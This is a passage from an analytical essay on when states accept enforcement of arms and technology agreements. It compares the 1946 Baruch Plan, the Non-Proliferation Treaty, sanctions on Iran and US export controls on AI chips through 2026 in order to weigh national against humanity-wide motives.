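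Much of the plan came from a report that the State Department had published in March. Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for the report, and most of the drafting was done by a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the consultants started from the fact that most of the steps that turn uranium ore into fuel for a power station also lead towards a bomb, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. To make that judgement unnecessary, the consultants proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the plants that made bomb material. Any government found running such a plant itself would then have broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

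The consultants also had political reasons for not relying on inspection alone. They thought crowds of foreign inspectors would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". They expected that governments would start secret programmes of their own if they suspected each other of cheating.

Baruch kept the authority but changed its powers. After mining companies objected to international ownership, he settled for a vaguer "dominion" over uranium and thorium. Acheson and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the committee, had seen the scheme mainly as a way to warn other countries of a bomb project early enough for them to respond. Baruch also wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the authority's plants. He estimated that a state that seized a plant could build a bomb within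 twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, and he proposed that they give up the veto for these offences.

The rule was formally equal, since Britain and the United States would have lost their vetoes too. But removing the legal veto would not have made a great power easier to punish, because a penalty strong enough to stop one might have meant war.

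### Who would disarm first

Baruch's terms mostly match the catastrophe column of the table near the start. The enforcer would also stop making bombs, the list of offences named no country, and the Soviet Union could join from the beginning. The timing was the problem, because the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch left the stages of this transition to later negotiation.

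This order reflected the views of Acheson's committee more than those of the consultants. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading scientific adviser, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people. Bush argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger forces. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted explicit stages to show where Americans would stand if another country double-crossed them.

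The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, but they reluctantly added a section on stages. In it, they assured readers that all the working plants would be on American soil during the transition, so the United States would still be ahead if the arrangement broke down. The report was public, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. A committee would meanwhile study how to ensure compliance.

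| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Inspection | Limited, because the authority owns the mines and plants | Free access for the authority's staff | Unspecified at first, later periodic visits |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties; early warning lets others respond | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws, and sanctions subject to the veto |
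| When the United States disarms | Left to negotiation | After controls and penalties are in force | Within three months of an agreement |

Each side wanted to keep its main advantage until the other had given something up. A promise of later restraint may be worth little to a rival. For example, suppose the transition the Americans proposed had five stages, and Soviet officials gave each one an 80% chance of success. They would then see only a 33% chance (0.8^5) that the United States would disarm at the end. Yet a survey of uranium deposits, which would open Soviet territory to foreigners, would come near the start. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the reverse problem, because the United States would give up its arsenal at once while inspection was still under discussion.

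American conduct during the talks added to the suspicion. In July 1946 Congress passed a law that forbade sharing even industrial atomic knowledge with other countries until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The same month the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. It also refused to help Britain build production plants, although Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to collaborate fully after the war. That refusal is equally consistent with a wish for monopoly and a fear of the technology spreading to anyone.

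Soviet officials also expected to lose most votes in the United Nations, where the United States had many friends. A control authority run by majority vote could have decided where the Soviet Union built its power plants, and its inspectors might have discovered how weak the country was after the war. In October 1946, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan before the General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly. The historian David Holloway describes the speech in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020).

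Some American officials believed that the nuclear monopoly would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant expected three or four. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. A country that expects to lead for 20 years has less reason to make concessions than one that expects to lead for four, so Groves's error may have made the American position harder to change.

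### How other governments voted

The commission adopted its first report, which contained Baruch's main proposals, on 30 December 1946. The ten supporters were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Nine countries besides the United States therefore endorsed punishment without a veto. The Soviet Union, the country most likely to be punished, abstained, as did Poland.

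The plan's supporters were less enthusiastic than the vote count suggests. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had expressed displeasure at American inflexibility. At one point in December, only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The discontented allies voted yes anyway. Most of the supporters also had no atomic project of their own, so the plan would have required them to give up little.

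Kihss thought the veto was the only major disagreement left, because Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make their everyday decisions by majority vote. But in later talks Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the Soviet Union would agree to periodic inspections but not to inspectors stationed permanently in a country. It voted against the commission's second report in 1947 and vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work in 1948. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The vote was not binding, and the talks ended in November 1949.

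### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

If Stalin was determined to have the bomb whatever the United States offered, we can learn little about the plan's terms from its failure. The evidence that he was determined is fairly strong. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In the Wilson Center article, Holloway concludes from the cables between Stalin and Molotov that both men followed the talks closely, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly, and proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose.

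The Soviet shift on inspection fits this reading. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He may have done this more to improve his public case than to prepare for admitting inspectors.

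Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". On that account, Stalin refused partly because of what he expected the United States to do, and nobody tested what he would have done if the Americans had destroyed their bombs first. Gromyko was also recalling the views of a dead superior whose decision had turned out well for Soviet power.

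If the plan had required the United States to disarm earlier, Stalin might have found it more embarrassing to refuse, and the allies who disliked Baruch's rigidity might have been pleased. The Soviet Union probably still would not have accepted the inspections that any reliable agreement needed. The Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence of how a target can explain its refusal than of why it refused. The American timetable let Molotov plausibly accuse the United States of protecting its monopoly, whether or not that was his real objection.

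### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

International relations scholars call the kind of appeal Baruch made securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. These might include secrecy, emergency spending or, in this case, giving up a veto. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, describes securitization as powerful but dangerous, because it can produce cooperation or excuse bad policy. The theory focuses on what the speaker claims to protect, which is usually a nation but can be all of humanity. When the claim covers the whole world or a large part of it, scholars call it macrosecuritization.

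Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, used this distinction to ask why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. The abstract of his dissertation, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts "humanity securitization", in which governments see a danger to the species and have room to agree, with "national securitization", in which they see a danger from each other and put national power first. Sears concluded that cooperation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". His contrast is close to the difference between the two motives for enforcing an AI agreement, although a government that feared a rival's AI might also believe that it was protecting humanity.

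Sears examined the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He proposed that three conditions decide which way of thinking prevails among the great powers: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the people at home who raise the alarm, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. In 1946 these conditions were poor for cooperation. The American nuclear monopoly was bound to end, generals and members of Congress wanted to protect atomic secrets, and American and Soviet leaders distrusted each other.

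Belfield reports that Sears counted biological weapons among the threats that the great powers had agreed to treat as existential. President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969, and the 1972 convention banned such weapons for everyone. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield therefore doubts that the convention should count as a success. Shared language about humanity's survival and equal limits for all did not produce compliance without a way to detect cheating.

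Three cases cannot show whether rivalry leads governments to talk about national security or whether such talk deepens the rivalry. Public language is also a poor guide to what governments think, since Baruch spoke for the peoples of the world while his colleagues worried about Soviet armies. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that a policy of protecting humanity can succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. On this view, a government need not put humanity first if it believes the danger also threatens its own country.

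Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, lists mutual restraint among the means of protecting humanity, which fits the argument that an enforcer should accept limits on itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an offer to China that depended on the United States clearly winning first. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's later work to AI, objects that Aschenbrenner frames the problem almost entirely as one of national security.

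*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears but gives more weight to doubts about the danger. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Many scientists wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know what harm it will do.

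The article also explains why the nuclear powers might keep their weapons after accepting the danger. They credit nuclear deterrence with preventing major wars, and a nuclear war seems unlikely in any given year. People alive today get most of the benefit, while other countries and later generations bear much of the risk. This helps explain why enforcement became one-sided, since the strongest states may still agree to limits on a technology they depend on, but mainly limits on other states.

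In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) look for another explanation of these failures in ideas about time, since calling a threat existential implies that humanity could end. If people find that hard to take seriously, removing rivalry between the great powers would not be enough.

A more basic objection is that nobody can speak for humanity neutrally. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that measures taken in humanity's name may serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Powerful states and experts would decide what counts as a threat and what emergency powers it justifies, and existing inequalities between states would shape their choices. Hobson and Corry add that states have often justified wars and interventions in the language of protecting human life. Sears raised the same problem in a message that Belfield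 quotes, asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

This objection applies even when the enforcer is sincere. Molotov could have believed what Baruch said about the danger and still objected to a voting system that favoured American allies. To answer the objection, an enforcer must accept the same limits as other states and share the decisions with them, for instance by letting states outside its alliance help judge whether a breach has occurred. But a body with enough members from every camp to seem fair may be unable to agree that anyone has broken the rules.

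### A treaty with two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, dropped Baruch's demand that all states give up nuclear weapons together. As E-International Relations notes, its preamble expresses fear of the devastation that nuclear war would bring to mankind. Its rules, however, divide states into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, and all other members must never acquire any.

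In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and its sixth article commits members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but without a deadline. By the criteria in the earlier table, the treaty reflects both fears. It addresses a shared danger and is open to every country, but it did not require the most powerful members to stop their nuclear weapons programmes.

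India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after further tests in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" because it let a few states keep a means of security that it denied to the rest. The complaint was partly self-serving, since India wanted the bomb. But India had also proposed in 1988 that all states give up nuclear weapons by 2010, and it had broken no promise under a treaty it had never joined. It could therefore object to the rule without having to explain, as a member caught cheating would, why it had agreed to it.

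After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and Pakistan responded with its own tests, the Security Council unanimously condemned both countries but imposed no sanctions. The United States and Japan imposed their own, but Russia and France did not join them. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group of states that controls nuclear exports exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. Many observers concluded that the United States wanted India as a counterweight to China. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The exemption is consistent with fear of a rival's dominance, since a state with that motive worries less about a friendly state's weapons than a rival's. Iran and several Arab states complain of similar favoritism toward Israel, which never joined the NPT and has never acknowledged its nuclear arsenal.

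The United States was stricter with other friends. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to abandon work that could have led to a bomb. An enforcer gets credit for holding its friends to the same rules only if other countries can see it doing so. The United States applied this pressure mostly in private, so these cases did little to persuade other countries that the rules applied to American allies.

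Lewis-Jones argues more broadly that relying on nuclear deterrence undermines the legitimacy of the American-led order, because a failure of deterrence could destroy the people it is meant to protect. This criticism would apply even if the nuclear powers enforced the NPT without favouritism, since the weapons they keep are part of the danger.

### Iran and the right to punish

The NPT contains no penalties. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find that a member has broken its commitments, the agency's board can report the case to the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers, can impose sanctions on other states and veto any against themselves or their friends, which is the arrangement Baruch wanted to avoid.

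On 9 June 2010 the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran by 12 votes to 2, with Lebanon abstaining. The Council had repeatedly ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at higher purity, a bomb. Russia and China voted for the sanctions although both traded with Iran. Their support had limits, and the final text did not ban purchases of Iranian oil.

Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions. Three weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. The day after they announced the deal, the United States said that the major powers had agreed on new sanctions. Brazil and Turkey argued that sanctions would damage a promising negotiation. Brazil enriches uranium itself, so it also had reason to worry about a precedent that might weaken the right of non-nuclear states to enrich.

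Both governments nevertheless said they would apply the UN sanctions, and Brazil adopted them by decree in August. Turkey said it had no duty to follow the stricter measures that the United States and the European Union added on their own. Both states thus accepted the Council's right to impose a penalty they considered a mistake. This is good evidence that approval by an agreed procedure can lead third states to comply even when they disagree with the enforcers. However, both states were legally bound to obey, and it is unclear how much they complied out of respect for the Council and how much out of fear of the consequences.

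The next dispute concerned a sanctions mechanism that came close to Baruch's ban on the veto. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in a deal with six major powers and the European Union, and the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. Any state in the deal could report that Iran had seriously broken it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China had in effect agreed in advance that they could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from renewed sanctions.

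Two attempts to use this "snapback" are especially useful to compare because they had the same target and relied on the same rule. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, including Britain and France, mostly arguing that a state that had left the deal could not invoke it. The United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost nobody applied them. Its allies shared its worries about Iran's nuclear work but still refused to accept the United States as an enforcer.

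Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, made the second attempt in August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the purity used in weapons. In September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with 4 members in favour, 9 against and 2 abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against Iran both times, so the Council did not split simply between Western and developing countries.

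Russia and China called the restored sanctions invalid. They and Iran argued that the Europeans had not delivered the economic benefits they had promised or followed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Iran also pointed out that Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, during a period of negotiations. The Europeans replied that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for years. Both sides' complaints had some basis, since Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions.

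Russia and China had voted for sanctions in 2010, when Iran's stockpile was much less dangerous, so the size of the danger cannot explain their opposition in 2025. The enforcers' broken promises may explain some of it, but relations between the great powers had also changed. Russia had invaded Ukraine, where it used Iranian-designed drones, and China was buying most of Iran's exported oil. A legal device that removed their veto could formally restore the sanctions but could not make Russia and China, two of Iran's major trading partners, apply them.

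### Why most states accepted unequal rules

Almost every state has joined the NPT. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely even though the five nuclear powers still had their weapons. This is substantial evidence that third states will sometimes accept enforcement from states that don't accept the same limits.

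A state that gives up the bomb under the NPT gains some assurance that its neighbours will do the same, whatever the nuclear powers do. This may matter more to it than the arsenals of distant powers. Argentina and Brazil had both explored the technology, but in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and they joined the NPT later in the decade. For most states a bomb would also have been expensive and of little use, so they gave up less by signing than India would have.

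Protection by a nuclear ally reassured some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Japan and West Germany. But Mexico and Sweden joined without such an ally, so protection cannot fully explain why states joined. Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union also helped. They submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, partly because neither wanted more nuclear states and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. Other states could therefore join without choosing a side in the Cold War. When Washington and Moscow later agreed on penalties, as they did over North Korea from 2006 to 2017, the UN Security Council could vote unanimously even though the states enforcing the penalties kept far larger arsenals than North Korea's.

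The promise of disarmament also made the unequal rules look temporary. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five powers has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. The nuclear powers boycotted the talks. The ban's supporters stayed in the NPT, which suggests they resented the inequality but still valued the limits on other states.

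An AI agreement could offer some of the same benefits, including assurance about neighbours and access to peaceful uses. An exemption for the enforcers would be harder to defend than it is for nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons have lived beside nuclear powers for decades, partly because a nuclear power would run a terrible risk by using its weapons against another. A state allowed to build superintelligence might escape that restraint, or its project might ruin everyone even if the state never decided to attack.

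## Observed reactions to US controls on AI chips

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and other governments have had four years to react. The controls are the closest observable case of one state coercing another over AI, but they do not enforce an agreement, because China never promised to limit its AI. China can therefore dispute the US right to impose them, whatever the US motive.

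The controls match the dominance column of the earlier table on all four questions. The United States has kept developing AI, exempted its closest allies, recruited the countries where the chip suppliers are based, and named no condition that China could meet to end the restrictions. The reactions are therefore evidence about one-sided coercion, and there is no case of mutual restraint to compare them with.

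### The reasons Washington gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports for the US Commerce Department, released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The department said that China used such technology for weapons, military planning and the surveillance of its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason in a speech. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

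Later measures combined the two reasons in different proportions.

| Measure | Military use or other misuse | Preserving a lead | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls, October 2022 | Weapons, military planning, surveillance | Sullivan's speech | Not a stated reason |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, surveillance | "U.S. AI leadership" | Not a stated reason |
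| H200 rule, January 2026 | National security in general | "technological superiority" | Not a stated reason |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Threats to national security | The United States as "global leader" | Not a stated reason |

Of the US controls on AI chips, the diffusion rule came closest to addressing safety. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned of what powerful AI could do "in the wrong hands". A trade-law summary, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes the rule as offering access to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations". These precautions were largely meant to stop adversaries from obtaining chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They did not address the risk that a model might escape its own developer. The November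 2026 measure has "super intelligence" in its title, a phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) applies to chips and servers already on the market.

The motives of limiting China's military and keeping a lead in AI are hard to separate, because a country with better AI will probably have a better army, but they suggest different rules. A government worried only about weapons could block chip sales to military laboratories and let banks and hospitals buy, whereas one that wanted to stay ahead would limit its rival's computing power across the whole country. The United States chose the country-wide limit. American officials argued that China's army can draw on any civilian company's technology. That is a fair reason for a broad rule, but it also means that the rule's scope can't show whether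 the stated military motive is the real one.

### The terms on which the Netherlands and Japan joined

If the US had embargoed only chips, China could still have made its own with Dutch and Japanese machines. In January 2023 the US, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chip-making equipment, but they never published its terms. Each country acted under its own law because CoCom, which had coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War, no longer existed, and its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia.

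That month, the Dutch trade minister had said that the Netherlands would not simply sign up to American rules. Her government was already withholding the licence that ASML needed to sell its most advanced machines to China. In March she wrote to parliament that the next most advanced type would need licences too, and the requirement took effect in September. Her letter did not mention China or ASML. Her stated aims were to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list in July 2023, and its trade minister said the government had no particular country in mind.

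Both governments restricted roughly what the United States wanted but declined to adopt its reasons. They also protected their authority over their own exports. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts, and in September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing those machines itself. When the United States extended its controls on foreign-made chip equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable rules. Even a government that disliked the American campaign could prefer this arrangement to having American officials decide what its companies may sell.

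The two countries still do not fully match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that bills before the US Senate would compel them to do so.

### The diffusion rule and who ranked where

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls from China to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 sorted countries into three groups.

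| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No limit |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Small orders without a licence; beyond these, 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement; more for approved companies |
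| Arms-embargoed states | China, Russia, Iran and others | None |

The top group included every foreign country with a supplier that an embargo would depend on. It excluded 19 of the United States' 31 NATO allies and 17 of the 27 European Union members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 excluded EU members.

The rule allowed a middle-group country 50,000 chips, enough to reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than a day. An allowance this large suggests that the rule was not motivated by fear of all large training runs. The White House said that it wanted to strengthen allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home". The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that the designers wanted to use chips as leverage over countries that might otherwise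 lean towards China.

The European Commission objected the same day. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its commissioners for technology and trade called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the single market into tiers. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule treated EU states and NATO allies unequally. Science Business reported in *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) that the limits could disrupt plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India and Israel also complained about their exclusion from the top group.

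These governments mostly wanted to be moved into the top group. The commissioners objected that the United States had ranked some of their countries wrongly, but did not dispute its right to rank countries by risk. The Carnegie Endowment did see a danger of wider resentment, because the rule described no route from the middle group to the top one and could look like an attempt to exclude the Global South permanently. A poorer country in the middle group would have had a complaint much like India's against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that, unlike India, it had never had the chance to negotiate the terms.

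On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, most of which was due to take effect two days later. One reason the Commerce Department gave was that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Protests from allies may have contributed to the decision, but American chip and cloud companies had also lobbied against the rule, and the new president had little attachment to his predecessor's regulations. The department did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

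The United States kept its controls on China after it dropped the diffusion rule, which had ranked its partners. The end of the ranking left European critics with no ranking to complain about, although nothing had happened to make American motives towards China look better.

### China's language and its use of rare earths

In October 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the United States was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization that December. The ministry used much the same language four years later in response to the remote-access rule. It said that Washington had overstretched the idea of national security and was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

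This consistency limits what we can infer from the statements. Between the two statements, Washington tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again, under presidents who justified them differently, and Beijing's description could apply to every version. Chinese officials may sincerely believe this description, but they would also have good reason to use it if they privately thought the Americans feared Chinese weapons, because an accusation of "hegemony" appeals to third states, unlike a claim that the Americans fear China's army.

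China responded by restricting exports of materials that other countries need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after a new round of US chip controls. It extended licensing to seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

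The largest escalation followed a US rule of 29 September 2025 that extended trade restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China would individually review licence applications involving the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The scheme closely resembled the American one, which also claimed authority over foreign-made goods.

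President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, but on 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. Each side suspended only its latest measures. China suspended its October measures for a year but kept its April licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, unless the suspension is extended, but the United States kept its chip controls.

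Neither government had to consider the other's controls legitimate to agree to the truce. China got the ownership rule suspended because it could stop factories in America and elsewhere, and a target with that much leverage may not care much about the enforcer's reasons. Third states also objected to measures that threatened their own supplies. European and Japanese governments protested against the Chinese controls because their carmakers needed the same metals, much as European governments had protested against the diffusion rule.

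The truce gave Beijing a new argument. When the remote-access rule appeared, the Chinese commerce ministry said that it departed from an "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Third states can assess this complaint about a broken understanding without deciding what the United States really wants. Neither ministry discussed whether advanced AI is dangerous.

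### Selling the chips for a share of the revenue

The claim that the controls served security became harder to defend in 2025. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just within the American limits. In April the administration required a licence to sell it to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. He said that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive had bargained him down.

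Charging the seller a fee does not make a chip less useful to an adversary's army. The government would collect $1.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, a small sum compared with any serious military danger. Either the danger was minor, which makes the April ban hard to explain, or officials were willing to give up some security for little money. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the deal showed China and America's allies that security principles were negotiable for a fee. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and by the end of August the government had not published a regulation for collecting the money.

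Officials also defended the sales on grounds other than the payment. Trump called the H20 obsolete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Officials argued that if Chinese firms could not buy Nvidia's older chips, they would buy from Huawei and help it improve. This argument makes sense if the goal is to keep China behind and dependent, but it makes little sense if the goal is to keep chips from the Chinese army, and none if the goal is to prevent dangerous training runs.

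In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, this time for 25%. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the measure of processing power that the American rules use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

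The conditions show the aim more clearly than the preamble does. Sellers must certify that American customers have enough chips, and a laboratory in the United States must test the shipments. Buyers must screen their own customers, which is a security measure. But a seller may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so China can have one H200 for every two that Americans buy. The bureau said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The cap comes close to defining enforcement by rank, because the amount China may buy rises with the amount Americans have.

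The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A firm in Shanghai had some chance of getting a licence for H200s, while its subsidiary in Malaysia could expect a refusal, even though American inspectors could probably check the chips more easily in Malaysia. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that such subsidiaries needed licences wherever they were, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The policy would look improvised to a suspicious reader, but it may have a practical explanation, since exports through third countries would be harder to count against the cap.

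The earlier security claims may still have been sincere. Different officials made them, and many members of Congress who supported the controls opposed the sales. But a third state must judge the United States as a single enforcer, and after August 2025 it had to consider that the United States might lift a restriction it had called vital in exchange for money. The United States was now in the position of the paid punishers in Alam and Rai's experiments, but it had not announced a limit on penalties, which had offset the effect of payment in those experiments.

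### The November 2026 rule and the states in between

Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which physical export controls do not prevent. The issue became urgent in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports allegations that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. The company denies wrongdoing.

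The United States issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule's two main parts. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that they will end up in China.

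The second part has a large exception for companies with American headquarters or American parents, provided that they meet reporting rules, as Singapore's government pointed out (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). An American cloud company in Johor can therefore buy chips without the permission that a Malaysian company there would need. The US government has more legal power over American companies, so it can more easily punish them for diverting chips. But the exception also gives those companies a commercial advantage, and foreign competitors cannot tell whether its purpose was easier enforcement or that advantage.

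The governments concerned responded mildly. Singapore said it does not condone companies using their association with it to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries". Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country did not want to become a hub for moving American goods to China, and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and consulting its industry. Three days before the rule appeared, Malaysia had started checking whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. In the statements Ang quotes, these governments neither endorsed nor disputed the American reasons.

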